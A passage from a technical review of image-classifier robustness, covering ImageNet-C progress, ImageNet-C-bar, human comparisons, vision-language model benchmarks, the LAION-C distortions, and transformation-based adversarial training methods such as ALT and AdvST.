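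The progress was also uneven. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet on brightness changes, but 89% as many on glass blur.

### Scores since 2019

*DINOv3* (2025) presents a seven-billion-parameter vision model of the same name that learns from unlabeled images. To test it as a classifier, its developers kept the model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output, using ordinary ImageNet photographs. They did the same with several other large models.

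| Model | Accuracy on clean ImageNet | Error score on ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 |

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50 and a plain error rate of about 58% on the same corruptions. DINOv3's error is lower by about two-thirds or more, whichever of these figures is the right comparison.

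The first five models differ by only two points on clean photographs, but their scores on corrupted ones range from 19.6 to 33.0. Among these models, accuracy on clean images is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on corrupted ones. Size isn't a reliable predictor either, because EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters and does much worse than DINOv3.

Li and colleagues found that the models they tested averaged close to 60% accuracy or more on ImageNet-C. They suspected that the test had become too easy for modern models, so they built LAION-C.

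### Training on images that resemble the test

Many of the gains between 2019 and 2021 came from data augmentation, or randomly altering the training images. To keep the test fair, researchers usually excluded ImageNet-C's corruptions from training. Mintun and colleagues showed that this precaution isn't enough. They trained networks on small images with several kinds of alteration, none of which was motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Shifting and rotating the training images helped, but changing their colours didn't. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid copies of a shifted image look much like motion blur.

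To measure such resemblances, they recorded how an alteration $t$ moves the features of an average image, with $\hat f(x)$ for the features of image $x$:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

They then drew 100,000 random alterations $a$ from a training scheme and looked for the one closest to the average effect of a corruption $c$:

$$d = \min_a \big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

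The formula takes the closest sample instead of the average because a few similar training examples are enough to keep error low. In one experiment, the training images had a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

Mintun and colleagues trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies a lot between photographs.

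If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To check this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten whose effects on the features were least like those of ImageNet-C. The resulting test, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboards, sparkles and wave patterns. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would have about the same error rate on both tests. The table gives the ResNet-50's error rates after different kinds of training.

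| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment (a learned choice of edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs in other styles) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix (blends of edited copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
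| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on the new test AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. The new corruptions aren't simply harder, since five other models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, and a small vision transformer had lower error on the new test (41.1%) than on ImageNet-C (44.5%).

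Resemblance to the corruptions can't fully explain the results, because Stylized-ImageNet doesn't look like any of them and still lost two-thirds of its gain. The result also depends on which ten corruptions are in the test. Without the checkerboard and one kind of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as ordinary training at 57.4%.

Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, found a similar effect with a simpler check. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with fairly strong random noise on every pixel. Its average error over 19 corruptions fell from 51.3% to 47.7%, but its average error over the 15 that weren't noise rose from 46.2% to 47.0%. Training on a mixture of nine kinds of random noise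 lowered both figures, to 39.7% and 41.9%. Greater variety in training seems to help, as Mintun and colleagues also concluded.

Researchers still use ImageNet-C-bar to look for this problem. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that compares how a network's early filters respond to clean and corrupted copies of an image. It keeps the most stable filters and replaces the rest with flipped and shuffled copies of the ones it kept. The method lowered mCE on ImageNet-C in all 11 of their main comparisons, but slightly worsened the ImageNet-C-bar score in four of them. With AugMix, for example, mCE fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar.

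Other improvements in the same experiments carry over to ImageNet-C-bar. A more modern training recipe, which includes stronger augmentation, lowered ResNet-50's score from 76.7 to 66.5 on ImageNet-C and from 79.4 to 66.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. ConvNeXt-Base, a newer network, scored about 53 on both. The overlap that Mintun and colleagues found is therefore a reason to check a gain on a second set of corruptions, but not to dismiss all progress on ImageNet-C.

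The second set is still hard for small models at its highest severity. *Later Is Better* (2026) used it to compare ways of reducing the number of image patches a vision transformer processes. At that severity, two small transformers averaged between 47% and 51% accuracy on a sample of 5,000 images, depending on the reduction method.

### Comparing models with people over the full range

ImageNet-C's five levels leave gaps. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured these gaps with Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the visual information in an image survives in an altered copy. They define the visual change from an image $x$ to a copy $x'$ as

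$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \max\big(0,\ 1-\text{VIF}(x,x')\big)$$

The measure of visual change is 0 for an untouched image and 1 when no visual information is left. Its range was divided into 40 bins, and a bin counted as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the range for brightness but only 33% for motion blur and glass blur. For Gaussian noise, it had almost no images with a change below 0.5.

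Their own test used 14 corruptions, nine of them from ImageNet-C, with settings drawn at random from the full range. To test what people can recognise, they recruited 7,718 participants through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a screen of noise, and then picked one of 16 categories. The models' answers were mapped from ImageNet's 1,000 labels to the same categories.

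For people and for each model, Shen and colleagues fitted a curve of accuracy against visual change. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over the full range. Let $A^h$ be this area for people, and let $A^{h>m}$ be the area between the curves wherever people do better than the model. Their human-relative index is

$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h}$$

A model scores 1 if it matches or beats people at every corruption level. A lead at one level can't offset a shortfall at another, because the formula leaves out the model's leads. A separate index, MRSI, measures those leads.

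None of the 21 models reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise, although the three best beat people once the visual change exceeded about 0.85, where human accuracy falls steeply. The gap between models and people was largest for blur. A standard ResNet-50 averaged 46.8% over the full range of glass blur and had an HMRI of 0.569, which implies that people averaged about 82%. Fine-tuning on about 12,000 corrupted images raised the network's accuracy to 64.7%, still well below that of people even though it had trained on glass blur.

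Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and networks is larger than tests with fixed corruption levels had shown. The finding is convincing for the models they tested, and the true gap may be even larger, because showing the images only briefly probably hurt the participants' performance. Testing the full range of corruption also changed some rankings. For example, one of two networks trained on stylised photographs did better than the other on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but worse over the full range.

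Human accuracy fell in nearly the same way under Gaussian and uniform noise, but most of the models were more accurate under uniform noise.

The study dates from February 2024. Its models range from AlexNet to the largest version of DINOv2, which then led the ImageNet-C rankings, and the only CLIP model was a small one. DINOv3's error score on ImageNet-C is about a fifth lower than DINOv2's, so the gap may have narrowed since. But ImageNet-C covers only a third of the range for motion and glass blur, so its scores don't show whether the blur gap has closed.

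### Vision-language models

Many current systems, such as vision-language models, write an answer to a question about an image instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Corruption affects their scores differently, because they can sometimes answer correctly without seeing the image.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters. It used 42 corruptions at three levels each and seven alterations with no levels, such as flipping the image, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine of the models, on samples from two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. The MMBench questions are mostly about what is visible in a picture, while those in MMMU-Pro are harder and rely more on academic knowledge.

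Saxena and colleagues also asked every question without its image. Average accuracy fell from about 88% to 41% on MMBench and from 36% to 24% on MMMU-Pro. A benchmark reveals less about the effects of corruption when models can answer its questions without the images. On MMMU-Pro, one small model did slightly better on average with corrupted images than with clean ones, probably because it hardly used the images.

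Two kinds of spatial distortion reduced accuracy the most on MMBench. Upsampling, which resizes the image and leaves artefacts, cut accuracy by up to 34 points. On average, its strongest level removed 66% of the benefit of having the image, and strong elastic distortion removed 54%. The nominal level of a corruption was a poor guide to its difficulty. A strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, while the mildest glass blur lowered it by 8.1.

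Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. Some of that loss may not reflect model errors, because these alterations can change the right answer when the question is about the colour of a car or which object is at the top.

Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that spatial distortions are so harmful because most of these models cut an image into small patches, and the distortions scramble the patterns inside each patch. This may be part of the explanation, but glass blur was also the corruption on which ResNet-50, which doesn't use patches, had improved least over AlexNet.

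The next table shows how size affected the MMBench results. A severe failure is a loss of more than a tenth of the model's clean accuracy. The last column gives errors relative to those of Gemma 3, averaged over all corruptions.

| Model | Parameters | Largest drop (points) | Settings with a severe failure | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 26.3 | 3.8% | 77.5 |
| | 8 billion | 30.2 | 5.3% | 70.8 |
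| | 30 billion | 29.4 | 3.8% | 62.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4 billion | 30.5 | 9.8% | 98.3 |
| | 8 billion | 31.7 | 8.3% | 81.2 |
| | 14 billion | 29.4 | 9.0% | 92.0 |
| Molmo2 | 4 billion | 33.1 | 4.5% | 79.2 |
| | 8 billion | 33.9 | 4.5% | 78.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 32.1 | 8.3% | 100 |

A model's family matters more than its size. Under strong shot noise, for instance, Gemma lost 12.9 points while the Qwen models lost 5.1, and the smallest Qwen model had fewer severe failures than any InternVL model. Larger models did no better in their worst cases. Only Qwen's relative error seems to improve with size, and this doesn't reflect noticeably better handling of corruption, because the largest model's relative error and its error on clean images are both about a fifth lower than the smallest model's.

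Developers also compress models to run on phones and other small devices. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, with SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters at 16 bits. The only corruption was a mild Gaussian blur, applied to 100 images that both models had answered questions about correctly. With the blur, each model got three wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy runs from 0 to 7 points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the models.

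The blur was also narrower than its nominal width of 2 pixels, because its window of five by five pixels cut off the outer part and left an effective width of about 1.3. Erol puts it at roughly the second of ImageNet-C's five severity levels, so the experiment did not test severe corruption.

Two further comparisons used too few images to be good evidence that compression and small size make a model more sensitive to blur. The compressed Qwen model fell from 100 of the 100 images right to 97 after blurring, while the uncompressed one got 97 right both before and after. But the compressed model started at 100 only because Erol had selected images that it got right. A smaller uncompressed Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, fell from 81 to 77.

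### Old failures and current ones

*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C as 25.7%, ranging from 13.0% on Gaussian noise to 55.0% on brightness. These are serious failures, but CLIP is an old model, dating from 2021, and was not trained on ImageNet for this test. In the DINOv3 comparison, newer models with a trained classifier do far better on average, though the two setups differ too much to compare directly.

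How a classifier uses a vision model can also affect its robustness. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tested classifiers that first score an image for concepts people can understand and then choose a label from those scores. The accuracy of one such model, listed under CIFAR-10, fell from 76% on clean images to 28% at the third level of motion blur and 9% at the fifth. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, it was 3%. The 3% is odd because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so giving the same answer every time would score 10%. The steep decline is believable, but the exact figures need checking.

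*SwordBench* (2026) found that Gaussian and shot noise were the only ImageNet-C corruptions that consistently lowered accuracy across the vision models it compared. It left out the fifth severity level because the corruption often hid the object. Some of the errors that other studies report at that level may therefore involve images that a person couldn't classify either.

Milder changes also affect large models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, such as JPEG compression and contrast changes. The edits altered the lists of numbers that the models produce for an image, which lowered the accuracy of classifiers that used those numbers. Fine-tuning made the models more robust without making them less useful.

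The general collapse on ImageNet-C that Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2019 is now mostly limited to older or smaller classifiers. Sharp failures on particular corruptions persist. The clearest recent evidence comes from Saxena and colleagues, who found that upsampling and elastic distortion harmed the performance of every vision-language model in their main comparison. Those were open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and they answered questions instead of choosing from 1,000 labels, so the results don't show how much performance the largest commercial systems or classifiers such as DINOv3 would lose. There is strong evidence that people handle blur better than models up to DINOv2, but the comparison needs to be repeated with newer models.

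## Designing corruptions that web-trained models have not seen

Since the web is full of noisy and blurred pictures, a web-trained model may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already learned from similar images. A tester can either remove such pictures from the training data or invent corruptions that are unlikely to appear on the web. Removing pictures requires training a large model from scratch, which few testers can afford, but it is the most direct way to measure how much familiarity matters.

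### Retraining CLIP on pruned data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP without the web images that most resembled a test set. They started with a 400-million-image version of LAION, removed near-duplicates to leave about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They measured how alike two images were by the cosine similarity of their CLIP features, which is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction.

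CLIP did better on familiar sketches. It correctly classified 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings whose closest match in LAION had a similarity of only 0.38, and 69% of those with an almost identical picture in LAION. But the sketches that are most common on the web may also be the clearest, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that familiarity helped.

The pruning experiment is a better test. For each test sketch $t$, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and then deleted every web image $x$ that was more similar still:

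$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

where $s$ is the similarity. The remaining images were no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet's own images are. This rule removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model that had trained only on ImageNet and was equally accurate on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches therefore explain only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead.

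The pruned data still contained millions of drawings, though. If a test sketch showed a dog, the rule deleted similar sketches of dogs but left most sketches of cats and chairs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* examined a version pruned against six test sets and found that at least 6.4% of the images were still drawings, paintings or other renditions.

That is why the same researchers trained CLIP on natural images alone. To find these images, they labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and used most of them to train a classifier that separates natural images from renditions. For comparison, they trained another CLIP on a random sample of LAION of the same size, 57 million images. The two models had almost the same average accuracy on natural test images (36.9% and 37.6%), but on renditions the model trained only on natural images scored 22.0% and the other scored 40.7%. Replacing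 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised the score on renditions to 40.5%.

The two results are compatible. CLIP can often classify a sketch without having trained on a close match, but it does much worse if it has hardly trained on drawings at all.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied the cases in between by training CLIP models on different mixtures of pictures and testing them all on the same sketches.

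| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images, clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles | 30.1% |
| All of these, plus sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles closed about two-fifths of the gap between the first row and the last. A kind of image that is absent from training can therefore still be fairly easy for a model that has trained on related kinds. But when quick doodles were the unfamiliar style, accuracy stayed poor despite the variety in training, and Kempf and colleagues found that the models shared few internal features between doodles and the other styles.

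All three experiments concern style, and none removed noisy or blurred photographs, so they support the suspicion about ImageNet-C only by analogy. Mintun and colleagues' work on augmentation is more direct evidence because it studied the corruptions themselves.

### The six distortions of LAION-C

Li and colleagues invented new corruptions, aiming for distortions too artificial to be common even on the web. Each one disrupts something a classifier might rely on.

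| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Mildest and strongest level | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 and 28 pixels wide | Edges and texture, while adding irrelevant objects |
| Glitch | Shifts rectangular regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart | 4 regions by 8% of the width; 20 regions by 200% | Overall layout and texture |
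| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, slanted strokes of the local colour | 224 columns with strokes 1 pixel high; 60 columns with strokes 8 pixels high | Contours and fine detail |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 150 and 1,000 shapes | The object's outline and the picture's colours |
| Stickers | Pastes on 16-pixel squares from other photographs | 100 and 1,200 squares | Parts of the object, while adding misleading ones |
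| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14-by-14 grid | Changes of 50 and of 150–255, on a scale of 255 | Consistent lighting |

(Li and colleagues' description of the mosaic treats 4 and 28 as the number of tiles per side, but their table calls them tile sizes. Only tile sizes make sense, because accuracy falls as the number rises.)

The source images are 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 273 for each of 16 broad classes such as dog, boat, chair and bottle. Li and colleagues removed photographs that showed objects from more than one class. Applying six distortions at five levels to each remaining photograph gives 131,040 test images. The test uses 16 classes instead of 1,000 so that people can take it too. With 16 classes, random guessing is 6.25% accurate. To score a model that chooses among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, Li and colleagues average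 its probabilities over the labels within each broad class, so that a class with many labels has no advantage.

The two distortions that cover the object are severe even at the mildest level. Li and colleagues estimate that the shapes hide 62% of the object at that level and 93% at the strongest, and that the stickers hide 66% and 92%. The 66% looks high, since the 100 stickers used at the mildest level can cover at most 51% of the whole picture. At the strongest level, the stickers' combined area is six times that of the picture.

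### How new the distortions are

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C.

The LAION-C paper reports that a search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms easily found similar pictures. This is good evidence that the old corruptions are familiar to web-trained models, but the paper doesn't report a matching search for its own six distortions, some of which resemble images already online. Photomosaics and glitch art are established genres, and the code for the glitch distortion was inspired by an open-source program for making glitch art.

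Li and colleagues argue that LAION-C is probably further from models' training data than a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, because it is much harder for the same models. Accuracy levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely between models on LAION-C. However, images can be hard for other reasons. Every model would fail on a plain grey rectangle labelled "dog", however many grey rectangles it had trained on. The argument is especially weak here because Li and colleagues chose distortions that were challenging for models in early trials, then set their strength according to how badly people or a model did. LAION-C would therefore have been difficult even if distortions such as mosaics were common on the web.

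The FID against LAION, about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on any model's accuracy. However, Li and colleagues give no FID for the undistorted photographs, which would also differ somewhat from LAION, so it is unclear how much of the 70 comes from the distortions. FID also compares whole collections, so a few thousand mosaics among hundreds of millions of pictures would barely change it. Yet Mintun and colleagues found that a small share of similar training images can keep error low. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' method would suit this question better, because a tester could find the closest LAION picture to each distorted image and check whether it has the same kind of distortion.

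LAION-C is probably less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on LAION, but Li and colleagues haven't shown that its distortions are absent from the web. There is even less evidence that the distortions are new to models trained on other data, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, whose developers haven't published their training sets.

### Models and people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also ran a laboratory experiment with 19 students, who classified 600 images each, or 11,400 in total. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The practice rounds used other distortions, so participants could not get used to the test distortions beforehand.

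The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. "Best model" is the highest score in each row among the 18 models with detailed results, so it may come from a different model in each row.

| Distortion | Best person | Average person | Best model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 50.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Glitch | 78.7% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
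| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4% | 53.1% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 34.3% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 29.1% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| All six | 55.2% | 47.0% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

The 67.5% in the last row comes from a single model, a giant vision transformer from the EVA family. The 55.2% combines the best participant's result on each distortion, because each participant saw only two of the distortions. Four of the 18 models still beat that combined score. Older networks scored far lower, with a ResNet-50 averaging 19.9%.

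The models' lead comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, where the best model beat the best person by 18 to 41 points. On the other three distortions, the two were within five points of each other, and people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. These smaller gaps are not very reliable, because a person's score on 300 images has a standard error of almost 3 points, and picking the best of about six people tends to inflate the best person's score.

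Li and colleagues describe the results as a shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming the best people. That is a fair summary for these distortions but not for every kind. Shen and colleagues' participants did better on blur than the models of early 2024.

Some of the lead may come from how the models were trained. The EVA and BEiT-v2 models learned partly by predicting the content of hidden patches, which is a little like practising on stickers, and Li and colleagues suggest that this helped. The four models of this type scored between 34.6% and 53.4% on stickers, while the other 12 vision models with detailed results all scored below 25%. But training on hidden patches can't fully explain success with covered objects, because the two BEiT-v2 models scored only about 12% on geometric shapes. Still, a distortion that is absent from the training images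 can resemble something in the training procedure.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model recognised the object. At the higher levels, the stickers cover nearly everything, and Li and colleagues think some models rely on the bits of background that remain. A patch of water, for example, would make "boat" a good guess.

To find out whether people and models get the same images wrong, Li and colleagues calculated their error consistency:

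$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, $p_e$ is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If they are both right or both wrong on 64% of the images, $\kappa$ is 0.25, and if this holds for all the images, $\kappa$ is 1.

For LAION-C, the values were at most about 0.45, similar to those found earlier for older models and other images. Higher accuracy doesn't seem to have made the models' mistakes more like people's. Li and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies from people. That may well be true, but the low values are hard to interpret without knowing how well two people agree, which the experiment couldn't measure because only one person saw each image. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found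 that people's wrong answers matched considerably less often when the distortions were severe. A value of 0.4 could therefore be well below the agreement between two people, or quite close to it.

### What fine-tuning recovers

Low scores could mean that the distortions had destroyed the information needed to classify the images correctly. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H, a very large vision transformer already trained on LAION and ImageNet, using more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions added.

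| Distortion | Before | After | After, strongest level only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 47.7% |
| Glitch | 69.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 92.5% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 14.3% |

Most of the distorted images evidently still contain enough information to predict the label. The exception is the strongest level of stickers. Even the fine-tuned model did only 8 points better than guessing there, so errors at that level are weak evidence about robustness.

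Li and colleagues' results for stickers and shapes are also inconsistent. The scores before fine-tuning in their breakdown by level average 45.4% for stickers and 12.3% for shapes, but their summary gives 24.6% and 64.4%. The sizes of the gains from fine-tuning are therefore uncertain for both.

A model's high accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show that a person could recognise the objects. Li and colleagues say the model probably learned to use features that people don't. They also treat the fine-tuned model's scores as an upper bound that no ordinary model should be expected to reach. The bound isn't strict, because a vision transformer that started from OpenAI's CLIP got 98.6% on the checkerboard without training on it, slightly more than the fine-tuned model's 97.8%.

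The experiment is better evidence of novelty than the distortions' difficulty alone. Fine-tuning raised ViT-H's accuracy on the vertical lines by 42 points, which probably would not have happened if the model had already trained on many similar pictures. The evidence is still indirect, because fine-tuning also concentrates the model on 16 classes and gives it far more examples of each distortion than the web would.

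### Scores that depend on the chosen levels

Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each LAION-C distortion so that either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, did no better than guessing. Low scores at that level are therefore partly by design, and they lower the average. Before fine-tuning, for instance, ViT-H scored 51% on vertical lines over all five levels but 59% over the first four. An average of 67.5% doesn't mean that a model would recognise two-thirds of unfamiliar images in general.

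Comparing models on the same images is more informative. Li and colleagues compared how ImageNet-C and LAION-C ranked 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so the two tests ranked roughly one pair of models in six in opposite orders. LAION-C therefore provides information that ImageNet-C doesn't, although using ViT-B to set the levels may have put similar models at a slight disadvantage.

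LAION-C's upper levels are so hard that at least one other study has avoided them. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Back to Source*, evaluated a method that adapts a vision transformer to changing conditions while the model is in use. They ran ImageNet-C at its highest level but LAION-C only at its third.

There seem to be no published LAION-C scores for the leading models of 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their results probably understate what current systems can do. Saxena and colleagues have since tested the newer GPT-5.4-mini on their benchmark, but most of the benchmark's corruptions are familiar kinds, such as noise, blur and weather.

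A high score from a newer model would also be harder to interpret. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the images and code are freely available online, so web-scraped training data could include them by accident. Anyone testing a model trained on such data should first find out whether it included LAION-C, or change the distortions enough to make them new to the model.

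## Searching over transformations instead of pixels

People designed LAION-C's distortions, and every model is tested on the same ones. An adversarial attack adapts its images to one classifier, but it searches over pixel values, which keeps the images close to the originals. Some methods combine the two approaches by searching for settings of an image transformation, such as the angle of a rotation or the weights of a filter, that raise a classifier's loss.

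Suppose that a transformation with a setting $\omega$ turns the image $x$ into $x'$. The search needs to know how the loss changes with $\omega$, and the chain rule gives this as a sum over all the pixel values:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \omega} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial \omega}$$

An ordinary attack also computes the gradients $\partial L/\partial x'_i$, but it raises or lowers each pixel value separately. A search over transformations has to change all the values together, in the proportions the transformation allows.

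A small step in $\omega$ can therefore change the whole image. If $\omega$ is brightness, raising it by 0.1 adds 0.1 to all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image (ignoring clipping), which moves the image a Euclidean distance of 38.8. The furthest point of the 8/255 norm ball is 12.2 away. Slightly brightening a photograph isn't a severe shift, but rotations, colour changes and filters work in the same way, and a chain of them can make a photograph look very different.

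The choice of transformation also determines what kind of shift the search can find. Changing an image's brightness, for example, cannot add speckle or move an object.

### ALT

Gokhale and colleagues' method, adversarially learned transformations (ALT), transforms an image with a small convolutional neural network $g$, which returns another image of the same size. A convolutional layer computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of a three-by-three neighbourhood of pixels. It uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so changing one weight alters the entire image.

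With $\phi$ for the weights of $g$, the search maximises the objective that Gokhale, in *Domain Generalization*, a set of lecture slides, gives for ALT:

$$L\big(\theta, g_\phi(x), y\big) - L_{TV}\big(g_\phi(x)\big)$$

The second term is total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. It discourages speckle and replaces a norm limit, so nothing in the objective keeps the new image close to the original.

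Training starts with a period on unaltered images only. After that, the algorithm does the following for each batch:

1. Give $g$ new random weights.
2. Take ten steps of gradient ascent on the objective, changing $\phi$ and leaving the classifier alone.
3. Pass the batch through $g$ to get the transformed images.
4. Update the classifier using both the original and the transformed images.

The classifier's training loss includes a consistency term, which penalises it for answering differently on the two versions of an image. If $p$ is its list of label probabilities for the original, $p_g$ the list for the transformed copy and $p_{mix}$ their average, the term is

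$$D_{KL}(p_{mix}\,\|\,p) + D_{KL}(p_{mix}\,\|\,p_g)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose there are only two labels, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.5 for the copy. The average is 0.7, and the two divergences are 0.154 and 0.082, so the term is 0.236. Gokhale and colleagues multiply this term by 0.75. When they combine ALT with another way of altering images, $p_{mix}$ becomes the average of three lists and the formula includes a third divergence.

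The consistency term trains the classifier to label the copy "dog" whether or not a dog is still visible. Total variation doesn't keep the dog visible either, because a plain grey rectangle has a total variation of zero, the lowest possible, and $g$ can produce one if its weights shrink to zero. ALT seems to avoid blank images mainly because ten steps are too few to reach them. That may be good enough for training, where an occasional blank image does little harm, but a tester who runs the search for longer can't rely on it.

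With zero ascent steps, ALT would pass each batch through a random network, much like RandConv, an existing method that filters each image with a random convolution. In a flat region of a greyscale image, the filter multiplies every value by the sum of its weights. A white digit on black might therefore come out grey, or clip to black if the sum is negative. Small filters shift edges by no more than a pixel or so, so they usually preserve the digit's shape while changing its colours and texture.

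### Chains of ordinary edits

Photo-editing operations can also serve as the transformation. *AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) uses 12 edits common in training image classifiers, including rotation, translation and changes of contrast, sharpness and hue. The method chains a random combination of up to three edits and searches for the strengths that most raise the classifier's loss. Each chain has at most seven adjustable numbers. Three of the edits (equalising, posterising and cutting out a patch) have no learned strength.

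One of the chains that Zheng and colleagues describe changes the brightness and then the hue:

$$\tau(x;\omega) = o_h\big(o_b(x;\omega_b);\,\omega_h\big)$$

An orange pixel might have red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Raising the brightness by 0.1 gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Turning the hue a third of the way around the colour wheel then moves each value to the next channel, which gives 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, a shade of green. If a whole 224-by-224 image had that orange colour, these two changes would move it a Euclidean distance of 172, further than strong Gaussian noise would. The search has to find only two numbers, the brightness change and the hue rotation.

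To find them, the method looks for the settings that maximise

$$\ell(\theta; \tau(x;\omega), y) - \lambda\,\|v - v'\|_2^2$$

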